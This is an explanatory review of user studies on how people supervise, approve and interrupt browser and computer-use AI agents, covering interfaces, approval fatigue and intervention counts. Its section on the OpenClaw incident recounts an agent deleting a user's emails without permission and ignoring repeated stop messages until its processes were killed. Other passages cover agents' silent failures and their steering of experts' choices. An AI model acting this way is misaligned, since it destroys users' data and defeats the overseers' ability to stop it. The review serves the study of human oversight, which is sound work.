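# How people supervise and interrupt AI agents that use browsers and computers: the user studies of 2024 to 2026

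## What can a person supervising a computer-use agent see and do?

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A web agent does this in a browser. Someone types a request, and the agent opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and returns a result. These systems can spend money, send messages and delete files, and they make mistakes, so their makers expect a person to supervise them by following the work, approving risky steps and stepping in when something goes wrong. Since 2024, researchers have run user studies to find out how much of this people actually do. The results depend a good deal on what participants could see and which controls they had, so this section describes those first.

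### The agent's loop

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) give the example of buying museum tickets. Suppose Dana asks an agent to buy two tickets to a city museum for Saturday.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes an agent that works in a loop. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the material the model reads before each decision. The model reasons in text about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then clicks, scrolls or types. The software takes a screenshot of the changed page, and the loop repeats until the model decides that it has finished or needs the user. In Dana's case, the agent reads the museum's home page, clicks "Tickets", reads the calendar that appears, clicks a date, reads the list of prices, and so on to the checkout.

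The loop is awkward to supervise for two reasons. First, early errors carry forward. If the agent clicks Sunday instead of Saturday, every later screenshot shows a normal-looking checkout for Sunday. Second, the model determines when the task is complete, so a message that the tickets are bought is only as reliable as that decision. Researchers can call the Sunday purchase a silent failure, an error that the agent does not report and nothing on the screen reveals.

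### What the supervisor sees

The best-documented supervision screen is in Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype that Microsoft Research built to study how people and agents work together. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain its design in detail in *Magentic-UI*, and Grunde-McLaughlin's group later used the prototype for its error-finding studies.

The system would start by showing Dana a plan of its steps in ordinary language, or by asking her a question if her request is too vague. She can edit the steps directly or type a message asking for changes, and the agent does nothing until she accepts the plan. For example, if she knows that resellers add a fee, she can specify the museum's official site. Mozannar and colleagues expected this step to help because clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less effort than correcting it after the agent has worked for minutes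 or hours. They also expected that people who had seen the plan could monitor the work less closely afterwards. However, the plan can only reflect what Dana or the agent already knows, so it will look fine even if the museum is closed this Saturday and neither of them has checked.

Once the agent starts, the screen splits in two. One side lists each action with a short description, grouped by plan step, with a progress bar for the steps. When a step is complete, its actions collapse. The other side shows the browser live, with an animation that previews each click. The system also stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. The agent finishes with a text answer, which Dana can check by expanding the steps or asking follow-up questions.

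Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the information the system gives about its progress the trace: the plan, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, and screenshots. The text is the model's own account of its work, so it can differ from the screenshots, which record the page. If the model misreads the calendar, it may write Saturday when the screenshot shows Sunday, and Dana will notice only if she compares them. The live view shows her the same evidence early enough to act on, but only if she is watching at that moment.

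### What the supervisor can do

An intervention is any act by which the person stops, corrects, redirects or replaces the agent during a task. In Magentic-UI, Dana can pause the run, type a correction or change the remaining steps. She can also click in the live browser, which immediately gives her control. This is a takeover, because she now carries out steps herself. Returning control is a handback. When she does this, the interface reminds her to tell the agent what she changed, because otherwise it might keep working from its earlier steps and, for example, put back a ticket she had removed from the cart.

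The agent can also interrupt Dana. If Saturday sells out while it is working, it may ask whether Sunday would do. Mozannar and colleagues wanted as few of these interruptions as possible, so they instructed the system to try everything else before asking the user for help. They set the threshold for asking with a paragraph of plain English, after informal trials, because they had no ground truth about when an interruption is worthwhile.

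Confirmation prompts, in which the agent pauses to ask permission before an action, follow a more mechanical rule. Magentic-UI's developers labeled each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always is, so the user must approve or refuse it. Clicking a button might be, so a second language model looks at the proposed click and decides whether to ask the user. Dana could undo a click that chooses a date on a calendar, so the second model may well allow it without asking her. If the agent chose the wrong date, she would then see it only at the end, in a request to approve a payment, where she is probably looking at the price.

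Operator, the other historical case, was a consumer product that OpenAI released in January 2025 to US subscribers of its most expensive plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take over the remote browser at any point, and the company trained the agent to ask them to do so for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. During a takeover, the system did not collect or screenshot what the user typed. Operator was also supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, so that the user could "double-check the model's work before it becomes permanent". On email and financial sites, it required the user to supervise actively, in what was called watch mode. A separate monitoring model could pause the task if it detected suspicious content on the screen.

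A person may take over from an agent for different reasons. Dana may type her card number because the agent asked her to, or grab the mouse because she saw the agent click Sunday. A log would show one takeover in either case, but only the second is evidence that she was watching.

Other agents have offered further controls. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and interviewed eight practitioners to map what designers have to decide. Their list of user controls includes demonstrating an action for the agent to copy and reverting to an earlier step, though they included some features that they had imagined rather than observed. Reverting would fix a wrong date on the calendar, but it would not undo the charge if the museum had already charged the card.

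### The controls on consumer agents in late 2026

OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since retired that product too. OpenAI's page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser on a remote computer. The basic controls have survived these changes, but their arrangement differs between products, most visibly at payment.

With ChatGPT's remote browser, Dana would by default approve each new website before the agent opens it. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, she can instead let the system check addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or she can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under all three settings, the agent should still ask in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. She can request a link that lets her take over. She can also close her computer and go out, since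 the task continues and pauses only when it needs her.

Google's agent in Chrome shows a plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task". *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists buttons to take over the task, give it back and stop it. At the checkout, the agent may ask the user to take over and complete the payment. Google tells users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk", and that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. According to the same page, subscribers to the top plan can make up to 200 requests a day, which seems too many for anyone to monitor closely.

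Anthropic's browser agent would not buy the tickets, because Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions the agent may not take under any setting. For the rest of the errand, Dana can choose among three modes: she approves each action, the system reviews its own actions for safety and asks her only when needed, or the agent skips approvals altogether. The newer side panel defaults to the self-reviewing mode and has no plan to approve beforehand, though the older panel still offers a plan in its manual mode.

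When OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, make a purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time.

The same errand can therefore end with a chat message, a user takeover, a refusal by the agent or a fingerprint scan, depending on the product. A study's raw count of interventions thus partly measures the product's rules. An agent that always hands the checkout to the user will produce more takeovers than one that asks for approval, even if their users are equally attentive.

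### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers have to distinguish trust, reliance and calibration, which people mix up in everyday speech. Trust is the person's stated belief that the agent will do the task properly, and they measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as approving an order or leaving the agent alone. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches how often the agent is right.

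A person's trust in an agent can be well calibrated even when they over-rely on it. Suppose an agent places ten ticket orders for Dana, getting eight right and putting the wrong date on two. Dana expected beforehand that about eight in ten would be right, so her trust is well calibrated. But she approves all ten without reading them, including the two with the wrong date. This is overreliance, which means accepting an agent's action or answer when it is wrong.

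Now suppose that she does read the orders and rejects two correct ones because of an unfamiliar booking fee. She has accepted eight orders in ten, which matches the agent's success rate, so on average her reliance looks calibrated. Yet she accepted both of the agent's errors and rejected two correct orders, so four of her ten decisions were wrong. This is why appropriate reliance, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe it, is judged case by case: people should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

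How closely people check an agent also depends on the stakes. Dana may think the agent rather unreliable and still leave it alone, because the museum gives refunds and checking is tedious. Or she may trust it a great deal and still read every order twice, because she can't afford to lose the money. Neither is obviously irrational. If a study finds that people rely on an agent they say they distrust, that finding alone doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

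### Four ways of studying supervision

To measure calibration properly, a researcher needs to know what the person believed and did, and whether the agent was right. The available study designs differ mainly in how much of this they capture.

The most direct way to study supervision is to have people use a working agent on real websites. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised three Magentic-UI tasks at once, including adding a pizza to a restaurant's cart and comparing the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets, and then ran a task they chose themselves. Sessions like these include the slow pages and half-formed requests of ordinary use, and the researcher can ask people what they were thinking. But the researcher does not choose the errors. One participant may get a flawless run while the next gets three mistakes,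 and anyone who edits the plan changes the task. With only twelve participants, it is then difficult to tell whether someone supervised carefully or just had an easier run.

Staged and replayed runs solve that problem by settling in advance which errors occur. In a replay, participants inspect a run that has already ended, as in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where another twelve people judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly plays all or part of the system. Liang and colleagues had a researcher pose as an agent for 20 users, who worked through six tasks in booking a vacation rental or shopping online. Some tasks contained deliberate ambiguities, errors or high risks. The study was meant to check their map of design decisions, but the same method could also measure vigilance. Because the researcher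 knows where the errors are, she can calculate what share people catch and compare one interface with another. However, these setups are artificial. Asking people whether an answer is correct tells them that it might not be, and planted errors may be far more common than real ones. Both probably make participants more watchful than they would be at home, although having none of their own money at stake could make them less so. Participants in a replay also cannot intervene.

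A company that runs an agent can use logs of everyday use to count pauses, approvals and takeovers over a great many sessions. It can also follow the same users for months as they spend their own money on errands they care about. Logs record what users did but not why. If Dana never touches the controls, she may have watched closely and been satisfied, or she may have been away from the screen. The log usually doesn't record whether the tickets were right, either. Trends over time can also mislead. If people who have a bad experience stop using the agent, the remaining users will look increasingly relaxed on average, even if no individual has changed.

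Surveys are the natural way to measure trust, and they reach many people cheaply, including people who have never used an agent. Researchers can also use them to ask about motives, which logs don't record. But surveys only record what people say they do. Dana may sincerely report that she always checks the date before paying, but her answer doesn't show whether she does.

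## How closely do people watch, and does that change with experience?

Hardly anyone has measured how much people watch a computer-use agent while it works. Researchers usually record clicks, messages and interview answers, which reveal little about what a person is looking at.

### Watching an agent on the screen

The best available measurement comes from a laboratory experiment on multitasking. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people with an average age of about 23 solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its window sat behind the arithmetic, so in the basic version, where the agent reported its progress only in a chat, participants had to switch windows to see what it was doing. A script logged which window was in front and for how long.

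On average, participants switched about 13 times in an eight-minute session and stayed with the agent for about 13 seconds at a time. If each switch was a visit to the agent, they spent just under three minutes with it, about a third of the session.

That is a fair amount of watching, but the researchers had tuned the task to produce it. They instructed the agent to put two errors into every column, and participants lost 12 points for each wrong entry and earned 3 for each correct one. In pilot sessions, smaller penalties led people to overlook the errors, and larger ones put them off using the agent at all. So the figure probably reflects those penalties more than how often Dana would check on her museum tickets.

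The experiment also gives a reason not to measure the quality of supervision by watching time. In another version, participants had a small window that stayed visible over the arithmetic and turned yellow, orange or red as the agent's failed actions increased. They also got spoken and visual summaries of what the agent had done. These participants left 1.3 errors per session in the spreadsheet, compared with 2.5 for those who had only the chat, and they didn't watch more. Their average visit lasted about 9 seconds instead of 13, although that difference could be due to chance.

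Window focus is a crude measure of attention. Someone can glance at a small status display without switching to it, or have the agent's window in front and follow its clicks but miss the rest of the page. Recording where people look would be better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did this with smart glasses, but its participants were supervising coding agents.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from people's own descriptions. When Chang and colleagues asked users of generative AI tools about long jobs, many said that they moved on to something else and checked back from time to time. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), ten of twelve interviewees, whose examples came partly from software work, said that they often watched the agent to catch errors, and eleven said that they switched to other work while it ran. At least nine must therefore do both, which suggests that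 asking only whether people watch is too simple. Nobody has yet counted how often people switch between watching and other activities while a browser agent runs their own errands.

### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

The only large-scale figures on how supervision changes with experience come mainly from coding agents, and largely from one product, Claude Code. Until August 2026, this Anthropic agent for writing and running software asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn on automatic approval.

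Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

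The most experienced users in these curves are unusual. To reach 750 sessions between late September and mid-February, when Anthropic published, someone had to average about five a day. Perhaps these users preferred automatic approval from their first week. If so, part of the rise reflects who kept using the product rather than a change in anyone's behavior. The default setting matters too, because every new user started with manual approval and some took a while to find the setting they preferred.

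Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they get. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and a quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which shows they can say no, although many of those rejections may have been only requests for changes.

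In the same August announcement, Anthropic reported a test of whether users refuse dangerous commands. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the developers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

This drop is the closest thing to a direct measurement of attention fading with use, though it covers one session rather than months. But developers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and a paid tester may worry less about a dangerous command than someone whose own files are at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that a second model would now do most of the approving. Still, 13.6% is so low that human approval looks unreliable unless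 these problems distorted the figure a great deal. The programmer Willison (2026), who was skeptical of some of the announcement's other security claims, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real".

The change of default also limits what we can learn from later logs. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The interval grew because the product stopped asking users for approval that August, so it doesn't measure a change in their trust.

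### Careless delegation or a change of method?

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. A pessimistic explanation is that they have stopped paying attention and step in only when something has obviously gone wrong. Anthropic instead interprets the rising interruption rate as a sign of "active monitoring", in which people no longer approve each action but watch the work and step in when needed, perhaps with better instincts for when to do so.

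A rise in interruptions with experience is weaker evidence of better supervision than it seems. People who approve actions automatically lose the chance to object at a prompt, so we would expect them to interrupt more whether or not their supervision has improved. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in ten of every hundred turns. A new user reads each prompt, refuses eight of the mistakes before they happen, and never interrupts. Months later she approves everything automatically and interrupts on five of the ten. Her interruption rate has risen from zero to 5%, but she now misses five mistakes instead of two.

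Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic notes in a footnote that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more input whatever the user's experience. The published curves are averages, so the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

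Anthropic finds a similar pattern among the agents that other companies build on its models. A person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both numbers are upper limits, since the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a human. The drop doesn't help to choose between the two readings, because even attentive people can't approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps.

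A third possibility is that people watch less because the agent needs less supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If this is typical, some of what looks like carelessness is a sensible response to a better tool. However, these are averages for one company's employees, and they don't show whether people intervened less on the tasks where the agent had improved.

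To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same people for months on tasks of similar difficulty, and to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. The most important measure would be the share of mistakes that people catch before any damage is done. If experienced users are monitoring the agent, they should already have its window open when it makes an error, and they should interrupt soon afterward even if nothing on the screen flags the error. If they have stopped paying attention, they will tend to interrupt late, after a visible failure or a long delay, and will miss most failures that aren't flagged. A much simpler first step, for a company with the logs, would be to report how often people interrupt during sessions that they approve automatically.

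### What developers check before, during and after a run

The developers in the best-known interviews on this subject hardly monitored their agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, twelve of them daily.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and cut large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned from bad experience not to "completely go hands-off", because the agent would make a technical decision in one part of a project and forget it hours later.

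Most participants did not set out to read the agent's reasoning during the run, and the few who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. Participants often noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer who stepped in to correct the agent found that it didn't get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Developers talked most about checking the result afterwards. How carefully they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer, who worked on software that other people's systems relied on, said "I read every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Because the agents produced so much code, developers also took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the summary of changes.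 They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

These interviews are evidence against the idea that users start actively monitoring their agents as they gain experience. They also suggest where some interruptions come from, since a person who glances up because a run is taking too long will appear in a log as having intervened. But the evidence is thin. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which the researchers think is a main reason they could skip watching, so people with hour-long runs might behave differently.

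It is also doubtful whether light watching and careful checking afterwards would suit browser agents. A developer can test code before releasing it, and Anthropic says this makes software unusually easy to supervise. Dana can't test her museum ticket purchase first, and by the time she reviews the agent's work she has already paid. Her last useful chance to check is when the agent asks her to approve the payment, which is the kind of prompt that Claude Code users accept 97% of the time. People may well give more attention to one such prompt per errand than to the fiftieth in a session, but the coding data can't show whether they do.

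### A user who noticed but could not stop the agent

Anthropic says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, discovered that she was not in that position while using OpenClaw, a personal agent that ran on a Mac mini and that she could message from her phone. OpenClaw issued typed commands instead of clicking through a browser, so this case is related to web agents but does not involve one.

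Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting. Willison (2026) reposted her account and described her screenshots, which show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it not to at 6:01, telling it to stop at 6:02, and telling it again in capitals at 6:03. It kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini. She could stop it only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as she wrote to the agent afterwards in a message quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

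A single anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. A study of attention covers only the noticing. In a log, Yue's messages would look like prompt and attentive supervision, but a stop message works only if the agent acts on it. Shutting down the program works regardless of what the agent does, and she could do that only from the computer itself.

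It also shows how experience can mislead. Her trials on the test inbox were evidence that the agent would wait for permission, but that inbox was too small to trigger the process that erased the instruction. Someone who has watched a browser agent handle twenty small purchases without trouble might likewise be misled when she gives it a long and complicated one.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

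In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them, so the person falls back on shortcuts and approves out of habit. Because the agent usually manages without help, the person gets little practice in judging its work and is poorly prepared for the rare occasion when it does need help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could become self-reinforcing if companies train later models on the responses of people who were no longer paying attention.

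The argument makes one claim about attention and another about skill, and the evidence for the first is stronger. The test with planted commands supports the claim about attention, at least within a session. For the claim about skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model, along with the interview study of the 17 developers, which Passi also co-wrote. They cite no study that followed people who supervise agents and found them getting worse at catching errors. The risk also depends on the task. A developer who stops writing code may gradually lose the ability to judge it, but Dana will still be able to read the date on a ticket.

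Expertise may protect people from an agent's influence less than one would hope, even before it fades. In a randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favor one option or another. The analysts went with the favored option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so this isn't overreliance in the strict sense. But the agent's preference largely predicted what the experts chose, even though they were present and formally in charge.

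The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that their position paper has identified a bad way of using people. If people are bad at approving hundreds of routine actions, they should be asked to make only the few decisions that need their attention. Anthropic reports that its classifier would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where human reviewers refused 13.6%. Mitchell and colleagues would keep people more involved by deliberately pausing the agent's work, rotating reviewers and training them to maintain their skills.

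The reply seems right about routine approvals, even though the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. It is a weaker answer to the worry that reviewers lose skill. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, and a reviewer who has approved nothing for months might be out of practice when such a change comes up. Researchers could test this by giving the same planted errors to long-time users of automatic approval and to people with matched expertise who have kept approving by hand.

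## How often do people interrupt, correct or take over, and why?

Researchers have been able to count interventions because they leave a clearer record than attention does. In two studies of web agents, people carried out roughly 15% of the steps themselves. That figure is probably out of date, because both studies used the same tool with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current agents far outperform. People's reasons for stepping in are likely to stay relevant for longer, and many have little to do with distrust.

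### Three researchers helping an agent

*CowPilot* (Huq, Ou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension from Carnegie Mellon University that lets a person and an agent share a task. At each step, the agent highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent goes ahead, even if the user is away. The user can also reject the step or pause the agent, take as many steps as she likes, and press a button to let the agent resume. The extension adds her actions to the history the agent reads, so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

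The researchers tried CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on its own copies of websites. The tasks covered five sites, including shopping, social and technical ones. Three of the authors acted as the users. The researchers also repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could do almost nothing by itself.

| Agent | Success alone | Success with a person's help | Interventions per task | Person's steps per task | Agent's steps per task |
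|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 0.73 | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 81% | 1.15 | 4.15 | 4.77 |

With GPT-4o, people took a little over one step per task, or 15.2% of all steps, and this roughly doubled the success rate. People working without an agent succeeded 89% of the time and took almost ten steps per task.

The 95% figure does not show what ordinary users could have achieved, because the three users had helped to build the tool, presumably knew where it tended to fail, and were there to supervise it. The lead over people working alone is also small, at fewer than two tasks out of 27. The agent marked its own success at the end of each task, and although the user could overrule it, an error neither noticed could have been counted as a success.

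The 15.2% figure also understates the person's help. The agent took the last step in only 52% of the tasks, so if 95% succeeded, the person must have finished about 43%. There were 73 interventions for every 100 tasks, so more than half of them probably ended with the person completing the task instead of handing it back. These takeovers were short, but they came at the point where the task succeeded or failed.

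A count of interventions can miss how much of the work people take over. Left alone, the Llama agent failed nearly every task, yet people stepped in only 0.42 more times per task than with GPT-4o. They stayed longer, though, with an average intervention lasting about 3.6 steps with Llama and 1.6 with GPT-4o. Someone who takes over after the agent's second mistake and finishes the task herself has intervened once, however many more mistakes the agent would have made.

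### Twenty people and 400 tasks

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Huq, Wang and colleagues recruited 20 people to use CowPilot with GPT-4o on the open web. They used the resulting dataset, CowCorpus, to train models that predict when a person will step in. The sessions probably took place around March 2025, since one participant asked the agent to schedule a meeting for Monday, March 17.

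Each person did 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone and came from Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. For example, participants had to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and look up the trade-in value of a video game. They chose the other ten tasks themselves. Most of these were requests for information, such as the price of the latest Honda SUV. Only about 5% involved shopping or booking a service, so the agent had few chances to do anything expensive.

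The participants were between 20 and 30 years old, and 18 of the 20 used AI several times a day. They had up to three tries at each task and chose which one to submit, so they could leave out a run they had abandoned in frustration, along with any interventions in it. This makes the data tidier than data from ordinary use.

### Four measures of intervention

To compare participants, Huq and colleagues defined an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the person is in control. They then calculated four measures for each participant from all their tasks combined.

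Suppose buying Dana's museum tickets takes ten steps. The agent does the first three and picks Sunday on the third. Dana pauses it and does steps four and five herself, going back to the calendar and clicking Saturday. The agent does steps six to nine, and Dana types in her card details at step ten. She has intervened twice and done three of the ten steps.

| Measure | Calculation | Dana's errand |
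|---|---|---|
| Frequency | interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | person's steps ÷ agent's steps | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | average position of the person's steps, where 1 is the end of the task | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

All four measures are attractive mainly because they are easy to calculate from a log. But none of them distinguishes the mistake Dana corrected at step four from the routine chore she did at step ten. The chore also lowers her handback rate, because it was the last step and left nothing to hand back. If the agent had still needed to download the tickets afterwards, her handback rate would have been 1 instead of 0.5, even though she would have behaved in the same way.

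### How much the participants intervened

Huq and colleagues report an intensity of 21.63% for the set tasks and 16.06% for the tasks people chose. People may have done less on their own tasks because those tasks were easier. They were shorter, averaging 7.0 steps compared with 8.7, and people may have picked things they expected the agent to manage. The difference is still a little surprising, because a participant has no particular reason to care which flight the agent finds on a set task, but might well have unstated preferences on her own task and need to step in when the agent ignored them.

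The published numbers aren't entirely consistent. On average, the agent took 7.1 steps and the person 1.6 on a set task, and 6.1 and 0.9 on a chosen one. The formula for intensity divides the person's steps by the agent's, which gives about 23% and 15%. But when presenting the results, the researchers describe intensity as the percentage of all actions that were human, which would give 18% and 13%. The published intensity figures are closer to the formula's results but don't match them exactly, and may be averages of the participants' individual ratios.

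The totals show a much larger discrepancy. Huq and colleagues count 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps in the whole dataset. With 200 tasks of each kind, the averages imply about 2,640 agent steps, which is close, but only about 500 human steps. The abstract of the 2026 EMNLP conference version, listed on Faria Huq's ACL Anthology author page, still gives the combined total as over 4,200.

The averages imply that people took about 16% of the steps, almost the same share as in the CowPilot test, while the totals imply 35%. The averages look more reliable, because the totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps would mean an intensity of 54%, far above either published figure.

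The larger total may be larger because it includes raw browser events. CowPilot records every click, scroll and hover while the person is in control, then uses a language model to condense these into a list of meaningful actions. Discarded attempts are a less likely explanation, because they would have inflated the agent's total too.

### Are there four types of user?

Huq and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into four groups based on the four measures. "Takeover" users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and fairly late, and did a lot, but sometimes returned control. "Collaborative" users made short, selective interventions earlier in the task and consistently returned control. The researchers first say that "hands-off" users rarely intervened, but later exclude them from model training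 because they never intervened.

These four groups are useful descriptions of what people do, but 20 participants, an average of five per group, are too few to show whether they are also types of people. The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so it would have returned four whatever the data looked like.

The takeover group seems to be based on especially little data. It accounts for 131 steps in the data used to train and test the models, including 11 interventions. An average participant's agent took about 132 steps over the 20 tasks, so either this "type" is one or two people, or the researchers used only part of its data.

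The handback rate is also unstable for participants who rarely intervene. Someone who steps in three times can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a single intervention on the last step of a task could move her into a different group.

Participants also chose half of their tasks themselves. Someone who asked the agent for ten simple facts would look hands-off, and someone who sent it to ten badly designed shopping sites would look hands-on, even if they had the same attitude to supervision. Huq and colleagues say that the patterns are consistent across tasks. A good test would be to group people using only the set tasks and check whether they fall into the same groups on the tasks they chose. Retesting the same people with a different agent would be even better.

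Some people never stepped in while others did so repeatedly, even though they all used the same agent for the same ten set tasks. An average intervention rate therefore describes few of them well.

### The reasons people gave

After the tasks, participants annotated what had happened and answered open-ended questions. Huq and colleagues sorted participants' reasons for intervening into three kinds and gave examples, but did not report how often each kind occurred.

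One reason people intervened was to correct the agent or get it unstuck. The agent might click the wrong thing, act too early (for example, by choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product), or repeat a useless action until the person stopped it. CowPilot had reported the same pattern among its own researchers, who stepped in when the agent kept producing the same invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

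People also stepped in because the agent's choices didn't match their preferences. Some had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent pick one they didn't want. Huq and colleagues also include cases where the agent ignored something the user had specified, such as shoes "under $100", though these seem closer to ordinary errors. A more accurate agent would need fewer interventions because it would respect the price limit, but it would still have to guess the brand or ask.

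The remaining reason people intervened was that the website was difficult for the agent. Agents struggled with drop-down menus, CAPTCHAs and pages whose layout changed, and sometimes part of a page failed to load. People helped the agent past these obstacles even when it had made no wrong decision.

The researchers include in the same category people who stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. People did this particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. It is the only behavior listed that plainly shows distrust, and the study encouraged it by letting people try the same task up to three times.

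Impatience probably played a part too, though it isn't among the three reasons. On the set tasks, the agent took about 93 seconds for its seven steps, or 13 seconds each. Huq and colleagues asked participants whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, and the average answer was 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral. A person who can see the right button may click it herself rather than wait another ten seconds for the agent, even if she thinks the agent is reliable. Anthropic also found slowness among the causes of the Claude Code interruptions it classified.

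### Help that doesn't stop the agent

CowPilot starts recording what a person does on the page only after they reject a step or pause the agent, so it would miss anyone who helped without taking control. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) also looked for this kind of help in *‘Here, Let Me Help’*. They observed 30 people in a laboratory using a web agent on live websites for 12 set tasks in shopping, travel and finding information. They analyzed interaction logs, what people typed and screen recordings.

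They distinguish explicit interventions, in which the user halts the agent or overrides its action, from implicit ones, in which the user guides the agent or prepares the page while the agent keeps running. Dana would intervene explicitly if she paused the agent to change Sunday to Saturday, and implicitly if she closed a cookie banner covering the calendar without pausing the agent.

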